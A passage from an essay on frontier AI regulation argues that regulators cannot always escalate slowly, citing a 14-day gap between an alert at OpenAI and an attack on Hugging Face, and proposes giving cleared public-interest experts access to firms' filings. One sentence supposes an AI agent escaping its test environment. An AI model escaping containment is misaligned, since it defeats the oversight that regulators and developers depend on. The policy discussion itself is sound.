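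Escalating slowly would be dangerous when harm could come quickly. Only 14 days passed between the alert at OpenAI on 27 June and the start of the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator following Northmoor's timetable would have reached the fourth step a week too late. Braithwaite treats starting at the lowest step as a presumption that a regulator can set aside. If an agent escapes its test environment, the regulator should suspend the test first and then discuss repairs. Publishing model weights also needs a stronger first step.

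Cooperation can also make a regulator too friendly with the companies it supervises. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the same right to sue companies. For frontier AI, a few security-cleared experts from universities or civil liberties groups could read the confidential filings. If they saw that Northmoor's screening was still weak and the regulator had stopped asking about it, they could ask a judge to order Northmoor to fix it.
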